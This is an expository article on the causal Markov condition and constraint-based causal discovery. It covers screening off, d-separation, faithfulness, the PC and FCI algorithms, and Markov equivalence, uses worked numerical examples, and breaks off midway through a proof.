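# The Causal Markov Condition and the Inference of Causes from Conditional Independence

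## What does the causal Markov condition say?

The causal Markov condition is an assumption that connects causes with probabilities. It applies to a set of variables, which are quantities or properties that can differ from one case to the next, such as a day's air pressure or whether a patient recovers. Under the condition, each variable is statistically independent of every other variable in the set except its effects, once its direct causes are held fixed. Statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists rely on the condition, usually with other assumptions, when they try to infer causes from non-experimental data. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is true and what kind of claim it is.

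The name refers to Markov processes, in which a system's past gives no further information about its future once its present state is known. Similarly, as the philosopher Scheines explains in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, once a variable's direct causes are known, the rest of the system, apart from the variable's effects, gives no further probabilistic information about it.

A standard example is the barometer and the storm. A drop in a barometer's mercury is correlated with a storm, which here means that the two occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so P(drop and storm) is greater than P(drop) × P(storm). If the two sides were equal, the events would be independent, and learning of one would not change the probability of the other. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both events, and the mercury does not cause the storm. On days when the pressure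 has fallen, a storm is just as likely if the barometer is broken and the mercury stays where it was as it is if the barometer works and the mercury drops. On days when the pressure has not fallen, the mercury also makes no difference to the probability of a storm. The drop and the storm are therefore conditionally independent given the pressure or, in the phrase of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, the pressure screens off one from the other.

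### Reichenbach's common cause principle

Reichenbach's own example, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), is a touring theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady each occasionally fall seriously ill and are replaced by understudies. Both illnesses are rare, but they tend to coincide because the two actors eat at the same restaurants, where the food is sometimes tainted. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted with probability .1, and each actor falls ill with probability .8 if it is tainted and .1 if it is not. Given the state of the food, the two illnesses are independent.

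Both actors therefore fall ill with probability .8 × .8 = .64 on a tainted night and .1 × .1 = .01 on a good one. Weighting these by the frequency of each kind of night gives an overall probability of .064 + .009 = .073. Each actor falls ill with probability .08 + .09 = .17, so if the illnesses were independent overall, both actors would fall ill with probability .17² = .0289. They both fall ill about two and a half times as often as this, although neither infects the other.

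Reichenbach generalised this into what philosophers now call the common cause principle. If events X and Y are positively correlated, then X causes Y, or Y causes X, or some earlier event Z causes both and meets four conditions:

- P(X and Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z)
- P(X and Y | not Z) = P(X | not Z) × P(Y | not Z)
- P(X | Z) > P(X | not Z)
- P(Y | Z) > P(Y | not Z)

The two equations express screening off, by the presence of Z and by its absence, and the two inequalities express that Z makes each effect more likely. Together they are enough to produce the correlation, as some algebra shows:

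P(X and Y) − P(X)P(Y) = P(Z) × P(not Z) × [P(X | Z) − P(X | not Z)] × [P(Y | Z) − P(Y | not Z)]

For the troupe, the right-hand side is .1 × .9 × .7 × .7 = .0441, which is the difference between .073 and .0289. The formula also shows that a cause that is always present produces no correlation, since P(not Z) is then zero. The philosopher Wesley Salmon presented the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for atoms as an inference to a common cause. *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that atoms are always present and so cannot produce a correlation in this way.

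The principle lets us infer a kind of cause from a correlation over many nights, but not from a single coincidence. If both actors are ill tonight, the probability that they ate tainted food is .064/.073, or about .877, so there is roughly one chance in eight that they fell ill by coincidence. Also, not every common cause screens off its effects from each other. If the actors also catch colds from the same stagehand, their illnesses stay correlated even when we know about the food, and we have to hold both causes fixed to remove the correlation.

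The correlation must also involve probabilities. English words that begin with "f" often have Spanish counterparts that begin with "p" (father and *padre*, fish and *pez*). We can count how often this happens across word lists, and the pattern points to a consonant in the common ancestor of the two languages. Fish and chips and Japanese tempura also have a common ancestor, a dish of the medieval Moors in Spain and Portugal, but the principle does not apply to them because their resemblance does not involve probabilities.

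### Causal graphs

Reichenbach's principle deals with two effects at a time, whereas the causal Markov condition deals with any number of variables at once and so needs a diagram, called a causal graph. An arrow runs from X to Y when X is a direct cause of Y, that is, when X makes a difference to Y that no other variable in the graph transmits. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, which builds a method of inference on the condition, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines give the example of striking a match. Striking it is a direct cause of its catching fire if the graph includes only those two variables, but an indirect cause if the graph also includes the heating of the sulphur on the tip.

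A variable's parents are its direct causes. Its descendants are its direct and indirect effects, which one can reach from it by following the arrows forwards. The graphs are acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, so they rule out feedback. They are usually called DAGs, short for directed acyclic graphs.

A path is a route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. A variable in the middle of a path can sit in it in three ways:

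- In a chain, X → Z → Y, it passes an influence on. A child's exposure to chicken pox leads to infection, and infection leads to a rash.
- In a fork, X ← Z → Y, it is a common cause, as air pressure is for the barometer and the storm.
- In a collider, X → Z ← Y, two arrows meet at it. A dead battery and an empty fuel tank both stop a car from starting.

The same variable can be a collider on one path and a link in a chain on another.

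### The condition as screening off and as factorisation

The condition has three standard forms, and one small graph can illustrate all of them. We can add two variables to the theatre troupe example. C is whether the company cancels the performance, which depends on who is ill, and R is whether the box office pays refunds, which depends on whether the company cancels. T is tainted food, and L and M are the illness of the leading lady and the leading man. The arrows are T → L, T → M, L → C, M → C and C → R. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of statistical tests, illustrates the condition on a graph of this shape.

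In its screening-off form, the causal Markov condition is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants, given its parents.

| Variable | Parents | Other non-descendants | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (tainted food) | none | none | nothing |
| L (leading lady ill) | T | M | L independent of M, given T |
| M (leading man ill) | T | L | M independent of L, given T |
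| C (cancellation) | L, M | T | C independent of T, given L and M |
| R (refunds) | C | T, L, M | R independent of T, L and M, given C |

The table illustrates two ideas. The first is about remote causes. Once we know who is ill, the food makes no further difference to whether the company cancels. The second is about variables that don't cause each other, such as the two illnesses. Here the condition adopts Reichenbach's idea about common causes. *Bell's local causality is a d-separation criterion* (2019) calls such variables "collaterals", and most of the controversy about the condition concerns them.

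Every entry in the last column is an independence or nothing, because the condition never entails that two variables are dependent. If a graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, the condition places no restriction on the probabilities. Inferring anything about the graph from an independence in the data requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that the only independences are those the condition entails.

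The factorisation form is a recipe for the joint probability of all the variables. One multiplies together the probability of each variable given its parents:

P(T, L, M, C, R) = P(T) × P(L | T) × P(M | T) × P(C | L, M) × P(R | C)

The factorization follows from the screening-off form. We first list the variables so that causes come before their effects. The probability calculus alone lets us write any joint distribution as P(T) × P(L | T) × P(M | T, L) × P(C | T, L, M) × P(R | T, L, M, C), where each factor is conditional on everything earlier in the list. The variables earlier than a given variable include all of its parents and none of its descendants, so screening off lets us drop everything except the parents from each condition, which gives the shorter product.

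If each of the five variables has two values, an unrestricted joint distribution takes 31 numbers to specify, and the factorised one takes only 11. The calculation for the troupe already used the first three factors, multiplying .1 × .8 × .8 to get .064, the proportion of nights on which the food is tainted and both actors are ill.

### Colliders and d-separation

The table doesn't show whether the two illnesses are still independent given both the state of the food and the refunds, or whether the state of the food is independent of the refunds given who is ill. We can answer such questions by inspecting the graph, using the third form of the condition, but this form depends on a peculiarity of colliders.

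In a fork, the two effects are correlated, but they become independent once we know the cause. The two causes in a collider can be independent, and learning about the effect then makes them dependent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the example of a car. The state of the battery and the amount of fuel in the tank are unrelated. But if the car will not start and the battery turns out to be fine, an empty tank becomes more likely.

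The troupe example shows how this happens. Suppose the food was certainly good, so that each actor is ill with probability .1, independently of the other, and suppose for simplicity that the company cancels whenever either is ill. The probability of cancellation is then 1 − .9², or .19. Given a cancellation, the leading man is ill with probability .1/.19, or about .53. If we then learn that the leading lady is ill, his probability falls back to .1, because her illness already accounts for the cancellation, whereas if we learn that she is well, it rises to 1.

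Neither actor has influenced the other. The news of the cancellation only rules out one of the four possible combinations, the one in which both are well, and in the remaining three, learning whether one actor is ill changes the probability that the other is. The direction of the change depends on how the causes combine. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), for learning of one cause to make the other less probable, as it does here, one cause has to matter less for the effect once the other is present.

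Pearl's graphical test, d-separation (the "d" is for "directed"), builds this in. Let Z be a set of variables that one holds fixed. Z blocks a path between X and Y if either of the following is true:

- some variable on the path that is not a collider belongs to Z;
- some variable on the path is a collider, and neither it nor any of its descendants belongs to Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. In its d-separation form, the condition is that X and Y are independent given Z whenever Z d-separates them. Spirtes and colleagues compare a path to a pipe with valves. The middle variable of a chain or fork is an open valve, a collider is a closed one, and conditioning on a variable flips its valve. Conditioning on a descendant of a collider partly opens the collider's valve. For example, knowing about refunds partly opens the valve at C because refunds are evidence of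 a cancellation.

Two paths connect the illnesses L and M, the fork L ← T → M and the collider L → C ← M. Holding only T fixed blocks the fork, and the collider is blocked because neither C nor R is held fixed. So the illnesses are independent given the food, as in the table. Holding both T and R fixed still blocks the fork but opens the collider, so the condition no longer implies that the illnesses are independent. Every path from the food T to the refunds R runs through L or M as a link in a chain. Holding both illnesses fixed therefore blocks all of these paths, and T and R are independent given L and M. The table does not list this independence, but it follows from the entries for C and R together. Pearl, Dan Geiger and Thomas Verma proved that d-separation identifies every independence that follows from the condition for an acyclic graph, and no others.

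### How the condition implies the common cause principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a short argument that uses d-separation to derive Reichenbach's principle from the causal Markov condition. Suppose that X and Y are correlated and that neither causes the other. If the condition holds, X and Y would be independent if the empty set d-separated them, so it does not. When nothing is held fixed, only colliders block paths, so at least one path between X and Y has no collider.

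Starting from X, the path cannot follow one arrow forwards and the next one backwards, because the variable between them would be a collider. So any backwards steps must come before any forwards steps. The steps cannot all be forwards, since X would then cause Y, or all backwards, since Y would then cause X. The path must therefore switch from backwards to forwards at some variable, and that variable is a cause of both X and Y.

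It remains to show that the common causes screen X off from Y. Hold all of them fixed, remote ones included. Every path without a collider is now blocked at its top. A path with a collider could have been opened only if the collider were itself a common cause, or had one among its descendants, which would make it a common cause too. But in that case the variable next to the collider on the path is a cause of that common cause, and so is one itself. It is not a collider, it belongs to the set, and it blocks the path. (It cannot be X or Y, or one of them would cause the other.)

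The causal Markov condition therefore implies the common cause principle, so any genuine counterexample to the principle is also a counterexample to the condition.

### The mathematical property and the causal claim

None of the mathematics so far depends on what the arrows mean. Whether a graph and a probability distribution over the same variables have the Markov property is a fact about two abstract objects. Scheines points out that one could define an "e-separation" or an "f-separation" and use it instead of d-separation to connect graphs to distributions. Some statisticians use graphs this way, as a compact record of which variables are independent of which.

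It is easy to find a graph relative to which a distribution has the Markov property. Spirtes and colleagues prove that for any distribution without zero probabilities, and any ordering of the variables, some graph that follows the ordering has the property. The ordering can even put effects before their causes, such as storms before air pressure. In an example from Scheines, smoking causes both yellowed fingers and lung cancer, so the true graph is a fork with smoking in the middle. A chain in which yellowed fingers cause smoking and smoking causes cancer entails the same single independence, between fingers and cancer given smoking. Any distribution that has the Markov property relative to the fork therefore has it relative to the chain as well. The two graphs differ in what they imply about interventions. If the chain were correct, staining people's fingers could change how much they smoke.

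The *causal* Markov condition is the further claim that the graph of the actual causes is one of the graphs with the Markov property. That claim can be false. Spirtes and colleagues write, "The Markov Condition is not given by God", and discuss ways it fails.

The name "causal Markov condition" refers to more than one claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Pearl uses it for a theorem about systems in which each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and an independent error term. Spirtes and colleagues use it for something closer to an empirical assumption about well-chosen variables in the large-scale world. Some disagreements about whether the condition needs defending arise from this difference.

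### Causal sufficiency

The condition is meant to hold only for some sets of variables. Suppose a researcher records only barometer readings and storms. Neither causes the other, so the correct graph has two variables and no arrows. Since neither variable has parents, the condition requires them to be unconditionally independent. But they are dependent, because air pressure, which the researcher left out, causes both.

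A set of variables is causally sufficient if it includes every common cause of any two of its members. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes makes this requirement part of the condition, which he states for sets with "no hidden common causes". *Causation, Prediction, and Search* allows a set to omit a common cause only if that cause has the same value throughout the population. The omission is harmless because, by Reichenbach's algebra, a cause that never varies produces no correlation.

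Sufficiency requires much less than a complete list of causes. The graph of smoking, fingers and cancer can leave out asbestos, which causes cancer but (as far as anyone supposes) does not cause smoking or stained fingers. It can also leave out the damage to the lining of the bronchial tubes that may come between smoking and cancer. But if a gene disposed people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, the graph would be wrong without it.

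If we leave the two illnesses out of the troupe's graph, the set of food, cancellation and refunds is likewise still sufficient, and the food becomes a direct cause of cancellation. The other four variables are not sufficient without the food, because it is the common cause of the two illnesses. When researchers suspect a common cause that they cannot measure, they can draw a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects, which gives a more general kind of graph than a DAG.

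This requirement is demanding for observational data, since whether a set of variables is sufficient is itself a causal question. Researchers who find a violation of the condition can nearly always attribute it to an unmeasured common cause, which is one reason the condition is hard to test.

### Where the condition came from

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced path diagrams into statistics in 1921, as part of a method for measuring how much of the variation in an effect each cause accounts for. The method used the correlation coefficients of Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, which the history *Wright's path analysis* describes as essential to it. Social scientists such as Herbert Simon and Hubert Blalock later worked out which correlations had to be zero in particular linear models, but they did not state a general principle linking a graph to its probabilities.

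Reichenbach came to the subject from physics. In *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, he hoped to ground the direction from cause to effect in the statistics of forks, which he thought nearly always open towards the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that he "would have done better to look to colliders", since colliders are the structures with a distinctive statistical signature.

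The general principle came from the statisticians Kiiveri, Speed and Carlin, who set out in *Recursive Causal Models* (1984) to standardise the path diagrams that different authors drew in different ways. They proved that, for strictly positive probability densities, the factorisation is equivalent to the independence of each variable from its non-descendants given its direct causes, and also to a more general criterion by which independences follow from the separation of sets in the graph. Pearl developed d-separation later in the 1980s, originally, according to Scheines, so that robots and other artificial agents could store and use large probability distributions efficiently. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines then made the causal reading of the condition an explicit axiom and used it in reverse, to infer which graphs could have produced the independences in data.

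## How do conditional independences point to a causal graph?

The causal Markov condition can be used in reverse, to infer from the independences in some data which causal graphs could have produced them. By itself, the condition excludes few graphs. It never entails a dependence, so it excludes a graph only if the graph entails an independence that the data lack. Adding an arrow to a graph can remove entailed independences but cannot create any, so the condition never excludes a graph for having an extra arrow. Glymour (2009) concludes in *Causation and Statistical Inference* that with the Markov condition alone, no method of estimating causal relations can be relied on to converge on the truth, however much data it uses.

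A small artificial system will show what further assumptions can do. X and Y are independent, each with variance 1, and two equations fix the other variables:

Z = X + Y + error

W = Z + error

Both errors have variance 1 and are independent of X, of Y and of each other. The causal graph has three arrows, X → Z, Y → Z and Z → W. (X could be rainfall, Y irrigation on a random timer, Z the moisture of the soil and W the growth of a plant.)

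Suppose too that everything is normally distributed. Two variables are then independent exactly when their correlation is zero, and conditionally independent exactly when their partial correlation is zero. The partial correlation is what remains of a correlation when one holds other variables fixed. For X and W with Z fixed, it is

[r(X,W) − r(X,Z) × r(Z,W)] / √[(1 − r(X,Z)²) × (1 − r(Z,W)²)]

The numerator is .5 − .577 × .866, which is zero. For X and Y with Z fixed, the same formula gives (0 − .333)/(1 − .333), or −.5. The table lists the results for every choice of variables to hold fixed. Y has the same correlations with Z and W as X does.

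| Pair | Nothing fixed | One variable fixed | Both others fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | −.5 (Z), −.33 (W) | −.5 |
| X and Z | .58 | .71 (Y), .33 (W) | .5 |
| X and W | .5 | .58 (Y), 0 (Z) | 0 |
| Z and W | .87 | .82 (X), .82 (Y) | .71 |

### Minimality and faithfulness

Suppose someone adds the arrow X → W to claim that X also affects W directly. The larger graph still satisfies the Markov condition, since it entails fewer conditional independences than the true one. In the equations, the new arrow adds a term with a coefficient of zero, W = Z + 0 × X + error. Causal minimality excludes such arrows by assuming that deleting any arrow from the causal graph would violate the Markov condition. Under this assumption, an arrow from X to W implies that X makes some difference to the probabilities of W for at least one setting of W's other direct causes.

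A cleverer rival survives minimality. Keep the equation for W, but let X cause Z, and let both X and Z cause Y:

Z = X + error (variance 2)

Y = .5 × Z − .5 × X + error (variance .5)

Raising X by one unit raises Z by one unit, which raises Y by half a unit. It also directly lowers Y by half a unit. The two effects cancel, so X and Y are uncorrelated, and the other numbers in the table also match those of the original system. No amount of data on the four variables could distinguish the two systems, although Y causes Z in the original and Z causes Y in the rival. The rival satisfies minimality, because removing any of its arrows would make the graph entail an independence that doesn't hold. For example, without X → Y the graph entails that X and Y are independent given Z, but their partial correlation is −.5.

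Faithfulness is the assumption that the only independences in the distribution are those that the causal Markov condition entails for the causal graph. This assumption excludes the rival graph, because X and Y are independent but the rival graph has an arrow between them and so does not entail their independence. The original graph does entail it.

The first three variables show how much each assumption contributes. X and Y are independent there, and no other independence holds. Of the 25 acyclic graphs on three variables, the Markov condition leaves seven: the collider X → Z ← Y and the six triangles, in which every pair has an arrow. Minimality removes the two triangles in which Z comes last, since their arrow between X and Y is idle. That leaves five graphs, and faithfulness leaves only the collider. (Scheines, who works through the same pattern, starts from nine graphs, which is the count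 if one also admits the two triangles whose arrows run in a circle.)

Given the Markov condition, faithfulness implies minimality. If an arrow could be deleted without violating the Markov condition, the smaller graph would entail an independence between the two variables the arrow had connected. That independence would hold in the distribution without following from the full graph, which faithfulness forbids. The cancelling system shows that minimality does not imply faithfulness. Most methods for inferring graphs from independences dismiss exact cancellation as a rare accident, but whether this is justified is disputed.

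### The PC algorithm

A constraint-based method infers a causal graph from conditional independence tests. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which Spirtes and colleagues set out in their book. It assumes the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) illustrates it on a graph of the same shape as the example here. To follow the logic, we can treat the numbers in the table as exact and ignore test errors from finite samples.

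Two variables are adjacent if an arrow connects them, in either direction. The algorithm relies on a two-way link between adjacency and conditional independence, and each direction of that link requires a different assumption.

- If two variables are not adjacent, some set of other variables makes them independent. This follows from the Markov condition and causal sufficiency. In an acyclic graph at least one of the two is not a cause of the other, and its parents screen it off from the other.
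- If two variables are adjacent, no set makes them independent. This follows from faithfulness, because nothing can block a path that consists of a single arrow.

Deleting a line therefore relies on faithfulness, and keeping one relies on the Markov condition and sufficiency.

PC starts with an undirected line between every pair of variables, six in all. It first tests each pair without holding any other variable fixed. X and Y have correlation 0, so it deletes the line X – Y. Faithfulness justifies this deletion because it implies that X and Y would be correlated if either were a direct cause of the other. The step goes wrong in the cancelling system, which violates faithfulness.

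Next, PC tests the remaining pairs with one variable held fixed. X and W are independent given Z, and so are Y and W, so PC also deletes the lines X – W and Y – W, again by faithfulness. PC records that it held no variable fixed when it deleted X – Y, and held Z fixed when it deleted the other two lines.

PC keeps the lines X – Z, Y – Z and Z – W because, in the table, their correlations stay well away from zero whichever other variables are held fixed. If any of these pairs were not adjacent, the Markov condition would require some set of variables to make the pair independent, and none does.

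PC now looks for unshielded triples, in which two variables are both adjacent to a third but not to each other. One is X – Z – Y, where Z could be a link in a chain, a common cause or a collider. If Z were a link in a chain or a common cause, the path would be open without conditioning on any variable, and by faithfulness X and Y would be correlated. X and Y are uncorrelated, so Z is a collider and the arrows are X → Z ← Y.

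Once the adjacencies are settled, one can reach the same conclusion without faithfulness. If Z were not a collider, only sets that include Z could block the path between X and Y, and the Markov condition would require one of those sets to make X and Y independent. But their partial correlation is −.5 given Z, and also −.5 given Z and W. Here the dependence that appears when one conditions on Z is positive evidence for the collider. PC does not test for this dependence and only checks whether Z was in the set that made X and Y independent.

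PC orients the edge between Z and W last. The set that made X and W independent includes Z. If Z were a collider between X and W, conditioning on it would open the path X – Z – W, and by faithfulness X and W would be dependent given Z. So Z is not a collider between them. PC already has an arrow from X into Z, and an arrow from W into Z would make Z a collider, so the edge must be Z → W.

The result is the true graph, out of the 543 acyclic graphs on four variables, found without experimenting on the system or knowing the order of events. In larger graphs, PC repeats the last step until it can add no more arrows. Because it assumes the graph is acyclic, it also orients any line that would complete a cycle if it pointed the other way. The modern version includes a fuller set of such rules, which Meek published in 1995, according to *PC — Peter–Clark Algorithm*, a manual page for the causal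 search program Tetrad.

PC is a refinement of an earlier procedure by the same researchers, which tests each pair of variables for independence given every subset of the others. With 37 variables of three values each, a test that holds 35 of them fixed must divide the data among 3³⁵ combinations, about fifty million billion, nearly all of them empty. PC avoids most such tests by fixing only variables that are still adjacent to one of the pair. In principle this loses nothing, since a variable's parents are always among its neighbours. The method is feasible when each variable has few neighbours, though wrongly deleting an edge early on can cause further mistakes later.

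### Graphs that no independence test can tell apart

PC does not always recover every arrow. Suppose we had never measured Y. The only independence among X, Z and W is that X and W are independent given Z. PC would delete the line X – W, find that Z is not a collider, and stop at X – Z – W with no arrows. Three graphs fit:

- X → Z → W
- X ← Z ← W
- X ← Z → W

The difficulty comes from the probability calculus, not the algorithm. P(X) × P(Z | X) equals P(Z) × P(X | Z), so any distribution that factorises according to one of the three graphs also factorises according to the others. In the example, the reversed chain yields the same correlations if Z = .75 × W + error (variance .75) and X = Z/3 + error (variance .67). Like the fork and the chain for smoking, yellowed fingers and cancer, the graphs still have different implications for interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside.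 Watering the soil by hand would make the plant grow if the first or the third graph is true, but not if the second is.

A Markov equivalence class consists of all the graphs that entail the same set of conditional independences. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) proved that two acyclic graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Equivalent graphs must agree on both for the reasons behind PC. Two variables are adjacent exactly when no set separates them. In an unshielded triple, the middle variable is in every set that separates the outer two if it is not a collider, and in none of them if it is. The harder half of the proof shows that these two conditions are sufficient, because every open path in one graph then has a counterpart in the other.

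A shielded collider, whose two parents are adjacent to each other, produces no such pattern of independences, so all six triangles on three variables are equivalent. The 25 acyclic graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes, and only four graphs are alone in their class: the three unshielded colliders and the graph without arrows. With only two correlated variables, X and Z, the graphs X → Z and X ← Z are equivalent, so independences cannot tell us which is correct.

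Researchers usually represent an equivalence class as a single graph in which a line has an arrowhead only if all members of the class agree on its direction. PC outputs a graph of this kind. Orienting its undirected lines requires other information, such as measurements of another variable. With X, Z and W alone we could not orient any lines, but measuring Y let us orient all of them. More generally, Spirtes and colleagues prove that for any two distinct equivalent graphs there are possible additional variables that would tell them apart, though this helps only if such variables exist and someone can measure them.

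The number of tests the inference requires also depends on the undirected parts. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, prove that if the largest group of variables with undirected lines between every pair has s members, no constraint-based method can be sure of the class with fewer than 2ˢ − s − 1 tests. For a group of ten, that is 1,013 tests. They also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit in the worst case. The number of tests PC needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of neighbours of the best-connected variable, which can be far larger than s.

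### Hidden common causes

PC assumes causal sufficiency, and researchers can rarely be confident of it. Without it, the collider in the example has rivals that are faithful as well as minimal. Suppose that neither X nor Y affects Z. Instead there are two unmeasured variables, U and V, independent of each other and each with variance .8:

X = U + error (variance .2)

Y = V + error (variance .2)

Z = 1.25 × U + 1.25 × V + error (variance .5)

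The equation for W stays the same, and all the correlations are again those in the table. The graph of the measured variables is X ↔ Z ↔ Y with Z → W, where double-headed arrows mark hidden common causes. Setting X by intervention would change Z in the original system but not in this one.

The link between X and Z could be an arrow into Z, a hidden common cause or both, and so could the link between Y and Z, which makes nine combinations. Scheines points out that we can still conclude that Z causes neither X nor Y, since this is true in all nine. If Z did cause X, the path between X and Y would be open at Z and, given faithfulness, X and Y would be correlated.

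The arrow from Z to W is much more secure. Suppose Z and W had a hidden common cause H. Then the path X → Z ← H → W would have a collider at Z, and conditioning on Z would open it. X and W would be dependent given Z, but their partial correlation given Z is zero. The same argument excludes an arrow from W to Z. So the independences in the table, together with the Markov condition and faithfulness, imply that Z causes W and that no hidden variable confounds the two, even without assuming sufficiency. Without additional information, a positive conclusion of this kind requires at least four measured variables.

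The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm, also by Spirtes and colleagues, carries out this reasoning for any number of variables. It puts a circle at the end of a line when the independences do not determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. For the example, it outputs X o→ Z ←o Y and Z → W. The circle at X means that X may cause Z, share a hidden cause with it, or both. Glymour and colleagues note that no method based on conditional independence alone could determine which.

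FCI can sometimes establish that there is a hidden common cause. Suppose four variables are linked in a row, A – B – C – D, where A is independent of C and B is independent of D. If B caused C, A would be correlated with C through B. If C caused B, D would be correlated with B through C. Neither correlation exists, so the link between B and C has arrowheads at both ends, which means that some unmeasured variable affects both.

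Adding a few symbols to PC would not be enough to handle hidden causes, because they also undermine its deletion of lines. Spirtes and colleagues imagine a chemist who suspects that a reagent A produces a compound D both through an intermediate C and by a route that bypasses C. He cannot control C directly, so he compares trials in which C happened to have the same concentration. He finds that A and D are still correlated and wrongly concludes that the second route exists. Impurities in the reagents affect both C and D, so C is a collider between A and the impurities, and holding it fixed opens a path from A to D. When C varies, A affects D through it. A and D are therefore dependent either way, although A is not a direct cause of D and they share no cause. When another chemist blocks C with a masking agent, the correlation vanishes.

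For this reason, a line between two variables in FCI's output does not always mean that one directly causes the other or that they share a hidden common cause. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first causes the second, perhaps indirectly. FCI also has to search beyond the immediate neighbours of two variables for a set that separates them, because the parents no longer suffice when there are hidden causes.

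### Known time order

We can infer the graph without assuming faithfulness if we know the order in which the variables take their values and that no variable causes an earlier one. Pearl proved in 1988 that the distribution then determines a unique graph, provided that there are no hidden common causes, every combination of values has positive probability, and the Markov condition and minimality hold.

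The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reasoning. As in the derivation of the factorisation, we take the probability of each variable given all earlier variables, and drop those that make no difference to it. The parents screen off the other earlier variables, so only the parents remain, and minimality ensures that all of them do. Requiring positive probabilities rules out cases in which one variable is an exact copy of another. Either copy would make the other redundant, so we could not tell which to drop.

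This takes only one test for each pair, as Franquesa Monés and colleagues point out: an arrow runs from the earlier variable to the later one if and only if the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one. In the example, if the order is X, Y, Z, W, the six tests are:

| Pair | Variables fixed | Partial correlation | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | none | 0 | no |
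| X, Z | Y | .71 | yes |
| Y, Z | X | .71 | yes |
| X, W | Y, Z | 0 | no |
| Y, W | X, Z | 0 | no |
| Z, W | X, Y | .71 | yes |

The method also works for the cancelling system. If Y comes after Z, the order is X, Z, Y, W, and the test for X and Y holds Z fixed. The test gives −.5 and so detects the arrow that PC would have deleted. However, using time order may require holding very many variables fixed, and someone has to know the order beforehand.

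Knowing the time order also helps when common causes may be hidden, though faithfulness is again necessary in that case. Scheines describes a case from the epidemiologist James Robins with three variables, X, Z and W, that occur in that order. X and Z are dependent, Z and W are dependent, and X and W are independent given Z. Since Z cannot cause X, the link between them has an arrowhead at Z, whether it comes from X or from a hidden cause. Z is not a collider, so the link to W must lead out of Z. Z therefore causes W, and they have no hidden common cause. The earlier version of this argument needed Y to establish the arrowhead at Z, but here the time order establishes it.

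### Assumptions about functional form

Independence tests use only a small part of the information in a distribution. Methods that make assumptions about the equations relating the variables can use the rest, and can sometimes determine the direction of a single edge between two variables.

For example, suppose X causes Z, with Z = X + error. X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error has the same distribution and is independent of X, so Z is −2, 0 or 2. Subtracting X from Z leaves the error, which is independent of X. In the reverse direction, the best linear prediction of X from Z is Z/2. The remainder, X − Z/2, is 0 when Z is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Z is 0. It is uncorrelated with Z but not independent of it. A linear function plus an independent error therefore fits only in the causal direction.

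For continuous variables, the linear non-Gaussian method generalises this to whole graphs. The distribution determines the graph uniquely if every variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus an error, the errors are independent of one another, and at most one of them is normally distributed. Glymour adds that this result does not need faithfulness, so one can recover the causal structure even when paths cancel exactly. With non-normal errors, the original system and its cancelling rival could therefore be told apart.

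The method cannot distinguish the two directions when the variables are jointly normal. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder is independent in both directions, as in the four-variable example. Glymour and colleagues argue that exactly normal variables should be rare in linear systems, since a sum of independent variables can be exactly normal only if every one of them is. They concede that the closer the errors are to normal, the harder it is to distinguish the directions.

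Additive noise models let the effect be a non-linear function of its causes plus an independent error. For almost all such functions the causal direction is again identifiable, even when the errors are normal. In a more general model, which also allows some distortion in how the effect is measured, the direction is identifiable in all but five kinds of case. These results depend on restricting the form of the function. If any function is allowed, one can construct an independent error in either direction, and for discrete variables one can then learn only the equivalence class from the distribution. These methods also need the errors to be independent of one another, and a hidden common cause would make them dependent.

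## Does the condition follow from determinism with independent errors?

The usual argument for the causal Markov condition begins with a view of where chance comes from. A variable depends on its direct causes in the graph, and also on influences that the graph leaves out. Suppose that the two together fix its value exactly, and that the omitted influences on one variable have nothing to do with those on another. The condition is then a theorem, which comes from *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (1991), by Pearl and Verma. It concerns systems in which every variable has an equation of the form

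X = f(parents of X, Uₓ)

These are structural equations, and the error term Uₓ stands for every influence on X that the graph omits. If the graph has no cycles and the error terms are jointly independent, the probabilities satisfy the Markov condition relative to the graph. This holds whatever form the function f takes.

The theatre troupe fits this pattern. Let U be a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and suppose the leading lady falls ill if U is below .8 when the food is tainted, or below .1 when it is good. The rule is deterministic, but to anyone who cannot observe U, she falls ill with probability .8 on tainted nights and .1 on good ones. The leading man follows the same rule with his own random number. If the two numbers are independent, the food screens off one illness from the other, as in the original example.

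### The proof

The general proof takes four steps.

1. Substitute the equations for a variable's parents into its own equation, then those for the parents' parents, and so on. Because the graph has no cycles, this comes to an end. It leaves the variable as a function of error terms alone, namely its own and those of its ancestors.
2. Choose any variable X. Its error term Uₓ enters only into X and the descendants of X. The parents of X and its other non-descendants are therefore functions of the remaining error terms.
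3. Uₓ is independent of all the remaining error terms taken together, so it is also independent of anything one can compute from them. That includes the parents and the other non-descendants, taken together.
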